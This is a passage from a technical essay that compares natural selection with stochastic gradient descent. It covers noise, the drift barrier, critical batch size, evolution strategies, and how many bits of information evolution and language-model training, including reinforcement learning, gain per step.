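In Grimmer's model, the total population is so large that it evolves without any randomness, and chance enters only when the modeller picks a group to follow. This differs from the drift that made the number of carriers unpredictable in the dish of 100 bacteria. A training run with the right noise therefore faithfully simulates one lineage, but the theorem does not imply that the whole population moves like a single run. To recover the population, we need many such runs, weighted by how much each lineage has grown.

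The result also requires that organisms reproduce asexually, that their fitness doesn't depend on what other organisms do, and that genomes vary continuously. Sexual reproduction would mix the lineages, so they couldn't be followed separately. If fitness depended on other organisms, the fate of one group would depend on the rest, and the groups' separate contributions could no longer be added together. Real genomes consist of discrete letters, but Grimmer replies that evolution can act on any material that varies and is inherited, and that biologists have long treated traits as continuous. That seems reasonable for height, which many genes affect slightly, but not for a resistance gene that a bacterium either has or lacks.

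### Whether this amounts to equivalence

The argument about the copy and the mutant first appeared as a proof that natural selection is equivalent to SGD under certain assumptions. A critic objected to the word "equivalent", mainly because the noise differs between the two processes.

Suppose half the training examples give two weights slopes of 1 and 2, and the other half give them slopes of −1 and −2. Over the whole data set, the slopes average zero. A batch of four may still contain three examples of the first kind and one of the second, which makes the average slopes 0.5 and 1. With a learning rate of 0.1, SGD then lowers the first weight by 0.05 and the second by 0.1. Another batch might raise both weights, but no batch can raise one and lower the other, because the two slopes have the same sign in every example.

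In the mutation model, fitness is flat in both directions, so all mutations along them have the same chance of survival. A mutation that raises the first weight and lowers the second is as common as one that raises both. The average movement is zero in both processes, but SGD moves back and forth along a single line while the mutation model spreads out in all directions.

The model's author replied that organisms also meet a varied sample of environments, and that a more detailed model could produce the same correlations. Whether it would depends on who shares the environment. If a whole generation shares it, as in Grimmer's model, one season can favour more of both traits and the next season less of both. Then the correlation appears. Ferretti, Kardar and Murugan (2025), in *Learning to generalize in evolution through annealed population heterogeneity*, study a population in which each organism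 draws its own environment afresh every generation, and they too compare this to training in batches. When selection is strong and mutation rare, the main effect is to reduce the effective population size, the size that determines the strength of drift, from N to about

N / (1 + V̄/f̄²).

Here f̄ is average fitness and V̄ is the average variance of a genotype's fitness across environments. If the standard deviation is half the mean, 100 organisms drift as much as 80 would without this variance. The variance strengthens drift, but it wouldn't make two traits change together as a shared batch does.

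A comparison that gets the noise wrong is probably riskier when training goes over the same data repeatedly than when every example is new. *Insignificance of SGD Noise in Online Learning* compares batch sizes on a large collection of text and reports that smaller, noisier batches led to a lower final loss when data was repeated. When every example was new, noise brought no such benefit and larger batches reached a lower loss. This evidence is only suggestive, because the experiment varied the amount of noise and not its shape.

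The critic next objected that in the general mutation model, unlike in plain gradient descent, the learning rate may change with the slope. The author considered this a minor difference, since Adam and other practical methods also adjust their steps. The critic answered that these methods differ in speed and in the solutions they find, which is why engineers keep inventing new ones. The work of Whitelam and colleagues settles part of the disagreement, because the Metropolis rule with a finite β gives a constant learning rate, while the rule that rejects every harmful mutation does not.

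Finally, the match holds only for infinitesimal steps. Suppose the loss near the current weight is x + 50x², with x = 0 at the start. The slope is 1, so SGD with a learning rate of 0.1 moves to −0.1, where the loss is 0.4 higher than at the start. A mutant at −0.1 would be less fit than its parent and would usually die. Selection acts on a mutant's actual fitness, which includes any effect of curvature, while an SGD step depends only on the slope at the starting point, however far it goes.

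The critic also pointed out that the gradient was bound to appear. Mutations in the model have no preferred direction and are too small for curvature to matter, so only the slope distinguishes one direction from another. Almost any process that tries small changes and favours the better ones would give the same result. In reply, the author conceded that the proof did not match the noise, and placed the model in a broad family of noisy gradient methods that includes momentum and Adam. This weaker claim is sound and supports conclusions that depend only on the average direction of small steps, but it is not enough to conclude which solution training will find.

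### Genomes without slopes

If a genome is a string of letters, it has no gradient, only neighbours that are better or worse. Batch noise may still have a counterpart. Angelini, Cavaliere and colleagues (2023), in *Stochastic Gradient Descent-like relaxation is equivalent to Metropolis dynamics in discrete optimization*, studied how to colour the points of a network so that no two linked points match. Their algorithm proposes a random colour change at one point and keeps it if it does not increase the number of clashes in a random sample of the links. They compared this algorithm with the Metropolis rule applied to all the links.

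Angelini and colleagues first paired each sample size with the temperature at which both methods stalled at the same number of clashes. The two methods then also took about the same time to find a hidden solution on networks of 1,000 to 100,000 points. A sample of 90 per cent of the links worked, whereas 86 per cent was too noisy and 95 per cent left the search stuck. But their "SGD-like" algorithm already works by trying random changes, so the result shows that testing mutants on a partial sample can act like temperature. It does not show whether backpropagation would take similar steps, because the problem has no slope for it to compute.

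### Conditions to check

A claim about the average direction of change needs fewer of these conditions than a claim about noise or the final solution. If one condition fails, the comparison may still be useful, but fewer conclusions carry over from one process to the other.

| Condition | What breaks when it fails |
|---|---|
| **Step size:** mutations are so small that fitness is nearly a straight line across them | Selection responds to curvature as well as slope, so the average step can leave the gradient. |
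| **Step length:** the average step is proportional to the slope | The direction may still be right, but the speed is wrong. A population may cross gentle slopes much faster, relative to steep ones, than SGD would. |
| **Mutation shape:** mutations are equally likely in every direction | The average step tilts towards the directions in which mutations are larger or more common. |
| **Noise shape:** competing organisms face the same sample of environments, as SGD's weights face one batch | Traits no longer vary together as weights do under batch noise. Predictions that depend on this noise fail, even if the average direction is right. |
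| **Recombination:** there is none, or it mixes the whole population and mutations have tiny, independent effects | Partial mixing breaks up successful combinations of genes, so neither a lineage nor a single mutation has a fixed advantage that one can follow. |
| **Speciation:** the population stays together | Groups head for different solutions, and their average describes none of them. Several separate training runs are a better comparison than one. |
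| **Frequency-dependent fitness:** an organism's fitness does not depend on what others do | The landscape changes as the population moves, and there may be no single function to climb. Training a model against copies of itself is a closer counterpart than SGD on fixed data. |
| **Discrete genomes:** the genome is continuous, or many genes of small effect make the trait nearly so | There is no gradient to follow. Only comparisons between neighbouring genotypes remain, and a useful change may require several mutations that bring no benefit separately. |

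## Measuring how strongly a single trait is selected

Evolution and stochastic gradient descent can push a trait in the same direction with very different strength, and in both, random change can outweigh the push. Biologists measure selection and random change, which they call drift, separately and then compare them. We can do the same for a weight in a neural network.

### Selection coefficients in practice

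The advantage in the dish of bacteria, s = 0.1, is unusually large. *Ancient DNA reveals pervasive directional selection across West Eurasia* (Akbari, Perry and colleagues, 2026) estimated s for millions of human variants, using DNA from 15,836 people who lived over the past 18,000 years. The study looked for variants whose frequency kept moving in one direction by more than ancestry could explain. In the 479 places in the genome that passed this test, the median size of s was 0.0086, and the range was 0.0043 to 0.043. The test misses weak selection, so the typical selected variant probably has a smaller s. An s of 0.01 is therefore a realistic example of fairly strong selection in humans.

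The selection coefficient, s, can change over time. A variant of the gene TYK2 that makes people with two copies highly susceptible to tuberculosis rose in frequency from almost zero to about 9 per cent between 9,000 and 3,000 years ago, with s = 0.023. It then fell to about 3 per cent, with s = −0.019. Averaging s over the whole period would obscure the strong selection in each direction.

### The fate of a new mutation

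In a population with an effective size of Ne = 10,000, where every organism has two copies of each gene, a mutation with s = 0.01 appears in one of the 20,000 copies. On average it leaves 1.01 copies in the next generation, but the number varies. If that number follows a Poisson distribution, the usual assumption for rare independent events, the chance of leaving none is e^(−1.01), or about 36 per cent. As *Fixation Probabilities of Mutant Alleles in an Ecological Context* points out, even a very useful mutation faces this risk, because it starts out rare.

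Let x be the chance that the mutation's descendants never die out. They die out only if the line from every copy does, which gives

1 − x = e^(−(1+s)x).

For small s the solution is x ≈ 2s, so our mutation has about a 2 per cent chance of fixation and is otherwise lost by chance. *Establishment and equilibrium levels of deleterious mutations in large populations* checked the rule by simulating a population of 250,000, with 200,000 trials for each value of s. The results were close to 2s when s was small and fell below it as s grew. The chance of fixation also depends on how unequally organisms reproduce. *Haldane's formula in Cannings models* gives a general version of the rule that divides 2s by the variance in offspring number, so doubling that variance would halve our mutation's chance to 1 per cent.

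A mutation that does spread takes roughly 2 ln(2Ne·s)/s generations to reach fixation, according to the approximation in *Sweeps in time*. Here that is about 1,060 generations, or some 30,000 years for humans. The rise from 10 to 90 per cent takes only about 440 generations. For the rest of the time, selection is slow because the variant is either rare or nearly universal, which makes the factor p(1 − p) small. A population a hundred times larger would not change the 2 per cent chance of fixation, but would almost double the time it takes.

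### The drift barrier

A mutation with no effect on fitness can also reach fixation by luck. Its chance is one in 20,000, since every copy of the gene is equally likely to be the ancestor of all later ones. Motoo Kimura's formula, which *The look-ahead effect of phenotypic mutations* sets out, covers every case from useless to highly useful:

u = (1 − e^(−2s)) / (1 − e^(−2Ns)),

where N is the number of gene copies, here 20,000. Harmful mutations have a negative s. The table gives the results relative to a neutral mutation.

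| Size of s | Chance of fixation if beneficial | Chance of fixation if harmful |
|---|---|---|
| 0.000005 | 1.1 times neutral | 0.9 times neutral |
| 0.00005 | 2.3 times neutral | 0.3 times neutral |
| 0.0005 | 20 times neutral | Less than a ten-millionth of neutral |
| 0.01 | About 400 times neutral | Practically zero |

The second row is the threshold 1/(2Ne), which the geneticist Michael Lynch calls the drift barrier. For organisms with a single copy of each gene, *Evolutionary scaling of maximum growth rate with organism size* gives it as 1/Ne. *Molecular Population Genetics* sets the threshold where Ne·s equals 1, but the factor of two hardly matters because the change from drift to selection is gradual. More important, the threshold depends on the population. A mutation with s = 0.00001 is almost neutral here, but in a population of a million its s would be 20 times the threshold.

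Lynch also uses the barrier to explain why mutation rates never reach zero. Most mutations that affect fitness are harmful, so selection favours more accurate copying of DNA, but only until the next improvement is too small to overcome drift. *What sets the mutation rate of a cell type* describes a pattern this would explain, in which vertebrates have mutation rates two to three orders of magnitude higher than single-celled relatives with enormous populations. The evidence among mammals is less clear. Yeast poses a more serious difficulty. *The rate and molecular spectrum of mutation are selectively maintained in yeast* reports that its mutation rate is over 3,000 times the level at which drift should stop selection from lowering it. So drift limits how far selection can refine a trait, but an imperfect trait may have stopped improving for another reason.

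### A threshold for SGD

Suppose the loss has a steady slope g with respect to one weight, and the slopes from individual examples scatter around g with standard deviation σ. Averaging over a batch of B examples reduces the scatter to σ/√B. Over T steps with learning rate η, the slope moves the weight by ηgT, while the noise typically moves it by ησ√(T/B). The directed change is larger when

g > σ/√(BT).

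With σ = 1, B = 1,000 and T = 10,000, the threshold is about 0.0003. The learning rate cancels out. BT is the number of examples processed, so in this calculation 1,000 steps on batches of 10,000 would give the same threshold.

This simplified illustration ignores curvature and changing gradients, both of which can raise the threshold considerably. Suppose the weight sits in a valley with curvature 1 and the learning rate is 0.01. The sides of the valley pull the weight back, so the effect of any one step largely disappears after about 100 more steps. Only the last 100 steps then count towards T, and the threshold rises to about 0.003. Repeated data can also make SGD follow a slope that is only an accident of the data. If the 10 million examples are really 1 million examples seen ten times, the average slope in the data set will differ from the true slope by about 0.001, so SGD can reliably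 follow an accidental slope of 0.0005.

Many traits depend on more than one weight, which can lower the threshold for each weight. If a circuit has 10,000 weights with equal slopes and independent noise, the slopes add up while the noise partly cancels, so the threshold for each weight falls by a factor of 100, to about 0.000003. If the noise pushes all the weights up or down together, the threshold does not fall.

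The drift barrier is inversely proportional to population size, whereas SGD's threshold is inversely proportional to the square root of the number of examples. They differ because drift limits how long selection can act on a variant. Over t generations, selection on a variant carried by half the population outweighs drift when s exceeds about 2/√(2Ne·t). This has the same form as the SGD threshold, with the number of gene copies in place of the batch size. But after roughly 2Ne generations, drift alone will usually have eliminated or fixed the variant. Setting t = 2Ne gives s = 1/Ne, which is within a factor of two of the barrier. Batch noise can push a weight in the wrong direction but cannot remove it, so a weaker slope can still outweigh the noise if training continues and the slope persists.

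### Critical batch size

For a single step, the threshold implies that slope and noise are equal when B = σ²/g². If we add up σ² over all the weights and divide by the sum of their g², we get the gradient noise scale. McCandlish, Kaplan and Amodei (2018), in *An Empirical Model of Large-Batch Training*, introduced it to predict the largest useful batch. In their model, the best possible improvement from one step is

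ΔL = ΔL_max / (1 + noise scale/B),

where ΔL_max is the improvement from a step without noise. A batch equal to the noise scale achieves half of it. A batch ten times larger achieves 91 per cent, for ten times the computation. The point at which larger batches stop being worthwhile is the critical batch size.

The derivation of this simple noise scale assumes plain SGD and a loss that curves equally in every direction, and language models satisfy neither assumption. Merrill, Arora and colleagues (2025), in *Critical Batch Size Revisited*, therefore measured the critical batch size directly. They took copies of a 1-billion-parameter and a 7-billion-parameter language model, saved at various points in training, and continued training each copy with several batch sizes. The critical batch size was the largest that still reached about the same loss after 2 billion tokens (word fragments). It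 was close to zero at the start of training, rose quickly, and levelled off at around 17 million tokens, or 4,096 documents of 4,096 tokens each. The noise scale underestimated it by several orders of magnitude.

Aach, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *OpenGNS*, found a smaller discrepancy in 433 training runs. The noise scale again tended to be too low for language models, where both quantities reached about a million tokens. It also tended to be too low for image generators, but too high for image classifiers. Some of the disagreement is over definitions. Aach and colleagues set the limit where a larger batch wastes more than 20 per cent of the computation, while Merrill and colleagues' test of whether the loss recovers allows more waste. The noise scale helps explain why a limit exists, but I would not use it to set a threshold for a particular trait.

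The critical batch size depends much more on the amount of data than on the size of the model. *Language Models Improve When Pretraining Data Matches Target Tasks* (2025) uses a law fitted to earlier experiments, in which the critical batch size is 22.91 × D^0.47 for a run of D tokens.

By that law, the critical batch size is about 390,000 tokens for a run of 1 billion tokens and about 3.4 million for a run of 100 billion. The same work keeps its batches at least 20 per cent below the limit to be safe. *How to Allocate Your Tokens?* (2026) likewise finds that the number of steps needed at each batch size barely changes with model size but does change significantly with the amount of data.

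Gradients in reinforcement learning can be noisy even with large batches. Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *When Do Larger Batches Help Scale LLM Reinforcement Learning?*, trained a 30-billion-parameter model on mathematics problems and recorded the length of the gradient. If a gradient is mostly noise, doubling the batch should shrink it to about 0.71 times its length. Between 512 and 8,192 answers per batch, each doubling shrank it by nearly this factor. Doubling from 16,384 to 32,768 shrank it only to 0.82 times its length. If the squared length is the sum of a signal part and a noise part, noise still made up about two-thirds of the squared length at 16,384 answers.

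Selection on a single trait can be much weaker than these figures for the whole network. If σ = 1 and the slope for one weight is 0.0003, the slope equals the noise in a single step only with a batch of about 10 million examples. SGD can learn such a trait only by accumulating the slope's effect over many steps.

### The price of blind variation

Unlike backpropagation, a blind search has to find the gradient's direction by trial. The cosine of the angle between two directions measures how well they agree, which is 1 if they coincide and 0 if they are at right angles. In a model with d parameters, the squared cosines between the gradient and any d mutually perpendicular directions add up to 1, so their average is 1/d. A random direction is therefore as likely to point downhill as uphill, and its cosine with the gradient has a typical magnitude of about 1/√d, or 0.001 for a million parameters.

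A random direction is extremely unlikely to lie close to the gradient. Kucharavy and colleagues give a formula for the chance that it falls within a given angle. In their digit-recognition network of 9,854 parameters, the chance of falling within even 87 degrees of the gradient is about one in 10 million.

Evolution strategies (ES) do better by combining many trials. They multiply each random perturbation by the change in score it produced, then average the results. Over N perturbations, the parts along the gradient add up in proportion to N. The parts at right angles to it partly cancel, but they are spread over almost d directions and still add up to about √(Nd). The squared cosine between the average and the gradient is therefore about

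N / (N + d).

Keeping only the best perturbation discards most of this information. With N = 10,000, its cosine is roughly 4/√d, while the average has a cosine of about 100/√d when d is much larger than N.

Zhang, Clune and Stanley (2017), in *On the Relationship Between the OpenAI Evolution Strategy and Stochastic Gradient Descent*, tested this kind of averaging on a network with 3,274,634 weights. With 10,000 perturbations, the estimate had a correlation of 3.9 per cent with the gradient from backpropagation, compared with the 5.5 per cent the formula predicts. They needed about 274,000 perturbations to reach 20 per cent, though the formula predicts 28 per cent for that number. Both measured correlations match what the formula predicts for half as many perturbations. This may be because OpenAI's method normally tests perturbations in opposite pairs, so each pair explores only one direction.

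A correlation of only 3.9 per cent was enough for the network to recognise 97 per cent of handwritten digits after 2,000 steps, compared with 98.7 per cent for SGD. However, each step required 10,000 trials, which added computation. This extra computation need not grow with the total number of weights if only a few directions affect the loss much, which may be why ES can work on models with billions of parameters.

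SGD's accuracy follows a similar formula. The squared cosine between a batch gradient and the true gradient is about B/(B + noise scale), where B is the batch size and the noise scale takes the place of d. Aach and colleagues found that the noise scale at a given loss stayed roughly constant across language models of 22 million to 1 billion parameters. In a blind search over all the parameters, d would have grown about 45-fold.

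### The cost of complexity

Biologists studied the same problem long before anyone trained large networks. In Ronald Fisher's geometric model, an organism has n independent traits, and fitness falls with distance from a single optimum. *Model genotype–phenotype mappings and the algorithmic structure of evolution* describes a mutation in this model as a random step that can alter every trait at once. A mutation one-tenth as long as the distance to the optimum is beneficial only if the cosine of the angle between it and the direction of the optimum exceeds 0.05. About 40 per cent of mutations of this length are beneficial when there are 25 traits, but only about 0.6 per cent are when there are 2,500.

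Smaller mutations are more likely to be beneficial, and for very small ones the probability approaches one-half, however many traits there are. But the advantage they give is also very small, and a new mutation with advantage s has only about a 2s chance of spreading to the whole population, so nearly all of them are lost. Mutations of intermediate size therefore contribute most to adaptation.

In 2000, H. Allen Orr calculated how the number of traits, n, affects the speed of adaptation. For mutations of a fixed size, the typical advantage shrinks in proportion to 1/√n. This reduces both the chance that a mutation fixes and the fitness gained if it does, so the rate of adaptation falls at least as fast as 1/n. Orr called this the cost of complexity. The 1/d in random search arises for the same reason, because the small cosine enters both calculations twice.

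The penalty for complexity depends on the assumption that every mutation affects every trait. *Modularity and the Cost of Complexity* (Welch and Waxman, 2003) found that the penalty shrinks only to a limited extent if each mutation affects only some traits. But *The adaptive space of complexity* describes a later analysis of genomic data, which concluded that the actual pattern of effects had promoted the evolution of complexity. The mathematics of the penalty is sound, but the number of traits a typical mutation affects has to be measured. Similarly, the number of weights in a network may greatly overstate the number of directions that matter.

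### Comparing strengths across the two processes

A selection coefficient and a gradient have different units. If a programmer rescales a weight so that the same change in behaviour requires twice as large a change in the weight's value, the gradient and its noise both halve, but their ratio stays the same. The fairest comparison is therefore the factor by which the selection coefficient and the gradient each exceed their own noise threshold.

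Equal ratios can still lead to different outcomes. A mutation with s = 0.01 is 200 times above the drift barrier in our population, and a slope of 0.06 is 200 times above the SGD threshold. The weight is almost certain to move in the right direction, but the mutation has a 98 per cent chance of disappearing because it begins as a single copy.

We also can't compare the 1,060 generations of a sweep with the 10,000 steps of a training run, because selection tests whole organisms over their lives, while a training step measures slopes on one batch. Selection acts on many sites at once, so evolution isn't limited to one improvement per 1,060 generations. Akbari and colleagues estimate that their data contain more than 3,800 separate episodes of selection, many of which must have overlapped. Recombination lets the selected variants spread largely independently. SGD also adjusts all its weights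 together, so measuring how much either process learns in total requires counting the bits gained per generation or per step.

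## Counting the information gained per step

We can measure the information gained by both selection and training in bits. One bit is the information that halves a set of equally likely possibilities. If two parents have 16 offspring and only two survive to reproduce, selection keeps one in eight, which supplies at most log₂ 8 = 3 bits.

### One bit per generation

Eliezer Yudkowsky (2007), in *Natural Selection's Speed Limit and Complexity Bound*, estimated that selection in mammals supplies roughly one bit per generation to the entire gene pool, not to each animal. Larger litters raise this figure only slowly, because doubling the number of offspring adds one bit and many deaths are due to chance rather than genes. According to *Speed Limit and Complexity Bound For Evolution (post summary)*, the figure for mammals comes from an earlier calculation by R. P. Worden.

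Yudkowsky then calculated how large a working genome such selection could maintain. A lethal mutation kills its first carrier, while a mildly harmful one may spread to thousands of carriers before it kills one. On average, each harmful mutation therefore leads to about one death or failure to reproduce, however mild the mutation is. Mammals miscopy about one DNA base in 100 million per generation, so Yudkowsky concluded that one bit of selection can protect at most about 100 million bases. There are four kinds of base, so each holds 2 bits, and the total comes to 25 megabytes.

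Yudkowsky's own simulation contradicted this. Wei Dai rewrote the program and found that the amount of genetic information a population could support scaled with the inverse square of the mutation rate, which might allow the whole human genome to be functional. Yudkowsky advised readers not to cite the 25-megabyte limit, but maintained that about one bit per generation fits the observed pace of evolution.

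In the comments, the computer scientist Scott Aaronson objected that far more of a genome can be useful than selection has picked out bit by bit. For example, a copying accident may duplicate a whole gene, and both copies may prove useful. Yudkowsky agreed, but answered that selection must still protect every useful base from copying errors. Aaronson came to accept this and illustrated it with a string of bits in which, at each step, someone corrects one bit and then two random bits flip. The string can't stay more than three-quarters correct, because at that level the flips spoil a net one bit on average, which cancels the repair. But the illustration allows only one repair per step, however long the string is, and recombination can do much better.

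### How recombination raises the limit

In a model by the physicist David MacKay, a genome is a string of G bits, each with one correct value, and fitness is the number of correct bits. The fitter half of the population reproduces in each generation. With G = 10,000 and random starting genomes, the average organism has 5,000 correct bits, and a typical organism differs from this by about 50. The fitter half average about 5,040. Recombination then gives each offspring a random mixture of its parents' bits, which preserves this average but creates new variation. If recombination fully restored the variation that selection removed, the next generation would gain about another 40 correct bits.

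The differences between organisms grow with √G, so the gain does too. Without recombination, the descendants of a few good genomes take over and the population has to wait for new mutations. MacKay found that it then gains at most about one bit per generation. Recombination also raises the largest genome a population can maintain from about 1/m bits to about 1/m², where m is the chance of an error in each bit. The same inverse square appeared in Dai's simulation.

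The model assumes that every bit adds to fitness separately. If the best value of one bit depended on many others, shuffling would break up good combinations and the gain could be much smaller. Real genes interact, but the model is a fair approximation for the many traits that depend on a large number of genes whose small effects roughly add up.

### A measure that allows for chance

MacKay's 40 extra correct bits aren't worth 40 bits of information, since half the bits in a random genome are correct anyway. Hledík, Barton and Tkačik (2022), in *Accumulation and maintenance of information in evolution*, avoid this problem by comparing evolution with and without selection. Imagine that the same population evolves many times under identical conditions. Let ψ(u) be the probability of outcome u with selection, and φ(u) its probability without. The information due to selection is

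D = Σ ψ(u) log₂[ψ(u)/φ(u)],

which statisticians call the Kullback–Leibler divergence. If selection always produces one particular base where all four would otherwise be equally likely, D is 2 bits. If drift fixes a base at random, the DNA changes but D stays at zero.

In the first generation of MacKay's example, the chance that any given bit is correct rises from 50 to 50.4 per cent. Over all 10,000 bits, this comes to only 0.46 bits of information, which is within Yudkowsky's limit of one bit per generation. But the information gained, D, grows with the square of the shift from 50 per cent. After ten generations at the same pace, each bit has a 54 per cent chance of being correct and the total is 46 bits. The tenth generation alone adds nearly 9 of these, so the limit fails on this stricter measure too.

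Hledík and colleagues prove that in one generation D can grow by at most

kN⟨C⟩.

N is the population size, and k is 1 for asexual organisms and 2 for sexual ones if selection acts on both parents. C, the cost of selection, is the sum of xw log₂ w over all genotypes, where x is a genotype's share of the population and w its fitness relative to the average. The angle brackets denote an average over the states the population might be in. C measures how strongly selection biases the choice of a single parent, and each generation involves kN such choices. The bound applies directly to how far selection determines the make-up of the population, and it also limits how precisely selection can specify a genome or a trait.

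When selection is weak, C is about 0.72 times the variance in relative fitness, so a population whose members are all equally fit gains no information. In the dish of 100 bacteria, C is about 0.0011, and selection can add at most 0.11 bits in the next generation. *Information Geometry (Part 16)* (Baez, 2017) also links learning to this variance. When changes in the population's shares are measured with the Fisher metric, the square of their speed under the replicator equation equals the variance in fitness.

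For humans, Hledík and colleagues take an effective population size of 10,000 and a cost of 0.03. With k = 2, the limit is 600 bits per generation. A million generations at that rate would give 600 million bits, a tenth of what the genome could hold. They doubt that humans gained this much, because strong selection is inefficient and selection that changes direction reverses its earlier effects, as happened with the TYK2 variant.

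Earlier limits were much stricter because they came from models without drift. If only the carriers of a new mutation can reproduce, the mutation takes over in one generation, but selection gains only one bit per unit of cost. Weak selection only changes the probability of fixation and can gain up to N bits per unit of cost, but it gains little from each mutation. For the mutation with s = 0.01 in the previous section, selection raised the chance of fixation from one in 20,000 to 2 per cent, a gain of only about 0.14 bits.

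Weak selection can also maintain information. Hledík and colleagues simulated 40 organisms with 1,000 sites under selection too weak to keep any single site reliably correct. Each site held less than a tenth of a bit, but together they held 88 bits, and maintaining them took only 0.0012 bits of selection per generation. This result weakens the case for the 25-megabyte limit, which assumed that selection has to protect each base separately. A limit of roughly that kind does apply without recombination, but how much information a sexual population can maintain is still an open question.

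### Tokens and episodes

In pretraining, a language model predicts each token of a text from the ones before it, so every token supplies an error signal. Toby Ord's *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* (Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, 2025) estimates how much information this signal carries. Picking one token from a vocabulary of 50,000 to 100,000 takes about 16 bits. Knowing how common each token is reduces this to about 11 bits, and a model that makes good use of the preceding text needs only about 3. John Schulman's *LoRA Without Regret* (Thinking Machines Lab, 2025) puts the usual loss at around 1 bit per token.

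Reinforcement learning (RL) with a pass-or-fail reward gives one signal per episode, which may run to thousands of tokens. Schulman shows why this limits learning to about one bit per episode. Policy-gradient methods, which most language-model RL uses, compute each update by multiplying the change in the weights that would make the model's answer more likely by the advantage, a single number for how much better the reward was than expected. That weight change depends on the model and its answer but not on the reward, so the update carries information about the reward only through the advantage. With only two possible rewards, this is at most one bit, even if the update changes billions of weights.

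An episode yields a full bit only if success and failure are equally likely. At a success rate of 1 per cent it yields 0.08 bits on average, and a model that never succeeds learns nothing.

An episode of 10,000 tokens thus supplies at most 0.0001 bits per token, 30,000 times less than Ord's figure for pretraining. Ord estimates a reduction of between 1,000 and 1,000,000 times, depending on episode length. DeepSeek-R1-Zero, a reasoning model, was trained on 5.3 million RL episodes, so by Schulman's count it received at most 5.3 million bits, less than a megabyte. Ord notes that these figures are upper limits and that a graded reward could carry more information. Schulman restricts his claim to policy gradients, because a method that also learned to predict its surroundings could get much more information from each episode.

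*How Can LLM RL Work Despite Information Theoretic Inefficiency* (2026) replies that RL can produce large gains in as few as ten steps, which is basically impossible in pretraining. It argues that most of the bits in pretraining concern wording that has little to do with any particular task, while every bit of reward concerns the task itself. It adds that training a model token by token on its own successful answers works less well than RL, even though the text is the same. This seems to answer the puzzle well, but the paper doesn't dispute the count of bits per step, and it concedes that RL needs a model that already succeeds some of the time.

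Tan, Du and Feng (2026), in *How Much Can a LoRA Adapter Memorize?*, measured how much information both kinds of training store. They attached an adapter, a small set of trainable weights, to a frozen language model and trained it either on correct answers, with an error signal for every token, or with pass-or-fail RL. The training data included random two-digit codes that the model could only memorise. Token-by-token training stored 92 per cent of the bits in these codes, and RL stored none. Even when a code appeared 64 times in the data and the model attempted it 1,536 times during RL, the model guessed the code correctly at most ten times.

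On three-digit addition, which the model could mostly do already, both methods reached about the same accuracy. RL did store about 57 bits specific to its 2,000 training examples, compared with 193 for the other method. RL reinforces every token of a rewarded answer, so it can memorise answers that the model often gives. The one-bit limit matters most for answers that the model almost never gives.

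### Storage in genomes and weights

The human genome has about 3 billion bases, which at 2 bits each could hold 6 billion bits, or 750 megabytes. In *How much do language models memorize?*, Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025) measured the capacity of small language models by training them on random sequences. Such data contain no patterns, so a model can predict them better than chance only by storing them. As the data set grew, storage levelled off at about 3.6 bits per weight. Doubling the precision of each weight from 16 to 32 bits raised capacity only from about 3.5 to 3.8 bits per weight.

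At 3.6 bits per weight, a model with 8 billion weights can store 28.8 billion bits, or 3.6 gigabytes, nearly five times the genome's maximum. But the number of bits per weight varies between experiments. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (2026) gives 2 to 4, and Tan and colleagues measured 3.95 for a whole model and 2.0 to 3.4 for most adapters. *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* (2026) found 0.78 for its family of networks. At that rate, the same 8-billion-weight model would hold 785 megabytes, almost exactly the size of the genome.

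The comparison also overstates how much information selection has put into the genome, because the 750 megabytes include every base, whether or not selection has influenced it. Hledík and colleagues cite an estimate that less than 15 per cent of the human genome is under detectable selection, which would be about 110 megabytes at most. Weak selection on the rest may add to this.

Morris and colleagues mention a model with 8 billion weights that was trained on 15 trillion tokens. If each token supplied 1 bit, the model received about 520 times as many bits as it could store. In their experiments on real text, models memorised individual passages until they reached capacity, then began to replace these with general patterns.

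Ord finds a much closer match between the bits a model receives and the bits it can store, but the match is probably a coincidence. Assuming that GPT-4 has a trillion weights and learned from 10 trillion tokens, he calculates a capacity of about 3 bits per token, the same as his estimate of what each token supplies. This assumes that each weight stores about 30 bits, close to the full precision of a 32-bit number. With the measured capacity of 3.6 bits per weight, the result is 0.36 bits per token.

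### A thousand batches against a thousand generations

*Deep Differences Between AIs and Evolved Species* (2025), an online supplement to the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, claims that gradient descent can learn much more from a thousand batches of tokens than natural selection encodes in genes in a thousand generations. We can now test this claim.

| Process | Bits per 1,000 steps or generations | What the number counts |
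|---|---|---|
| Mammalian evolution, Yudkowsky | 1,000 | Rough estimate of the gain |
| Human evolution, Hledík and colleagues | 600,000 | Upper limit on the gain |
| Pass-or-fail RL, 512 episodes per step | 512,000 | Upper limit on bits received |
| Pretraining, a million tokens per step | 1 billion | Bits received, at 1 bit per token |
| Adapter learning random tokens, Tan and colleagues | 800,000 | Bits stored, as measured |

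The claim clearly holds for bits received in pretraining, which exceed even the upper limit for human evolution by a factor of more than 1,600. But stored bits are the fairer test, because the claim is about learning. The last row of the table is for an adapter with 1.15 million weights, added to a model with 1.5 billion. In 2,000 steps of only 4,096 tokens each, the adapter stored about 1.6 million bits, or about 800 bits per step. That is 800 times Yudkowsky's rate for evolution, but only a third more than Hledík and colleagues' upper limit.

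I think the claim survives, because evolution probably never came near that limit, and the adapter had less than a thousandth as many weights as the model and used very small batches. The supplement's statement that selection gains only a "handful" of bits per generation is less secure, since it may have gained hundreds. Nor does the claim carry over to pass-or-fail RL, where the upper limit is about the same as for human evolution. (The supplement goes on to draw conclusions about human and AI values, which a count of bits can't settle.)

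### Few bits, large effects

The number of bits stored is a poor guide to how much behaviour changes. In *Learning to Reason in 13 Parameters*, Morris, Mireshghallah and colleagues (2026) used RL to train a model of 7.6 billion weights on school mathematics problems, but adjusted only 13 numbers, which took up 26 bytes, or 208 bits. Fixed matrices spread the effects of these numbers through the network. RL involved 90,000 episodes, so the model received at most 90,000 bits, and the share of problems it solved rose from 76 to 91 per cent. Training the same 13 numbers on worked solutions raised the share to only 83 per cent.

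Part of this gain may come from learning the expected answer format, because in another evaluation the untrained model already solved 88 per cent of these problems. The result on harder mathematics is more convincing. Training 13 numbers raised the average score on six tests from 40 to 50 per cent, while training all the weights raised it to 55. The 13 numbers can't contain the mathematics, so training them must have drawn on abilities that the model already had.

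A small change to a model may still take a large search to find. Bridgewater (2026) describes a method that compresses what a model has learned through RL into a few kilobytes. The method first runs RL with no limit on the number of weights it can adjust, then trains a much smaller set to imitate the result, because RL often does worse when it can adjust only a few weights from the start.

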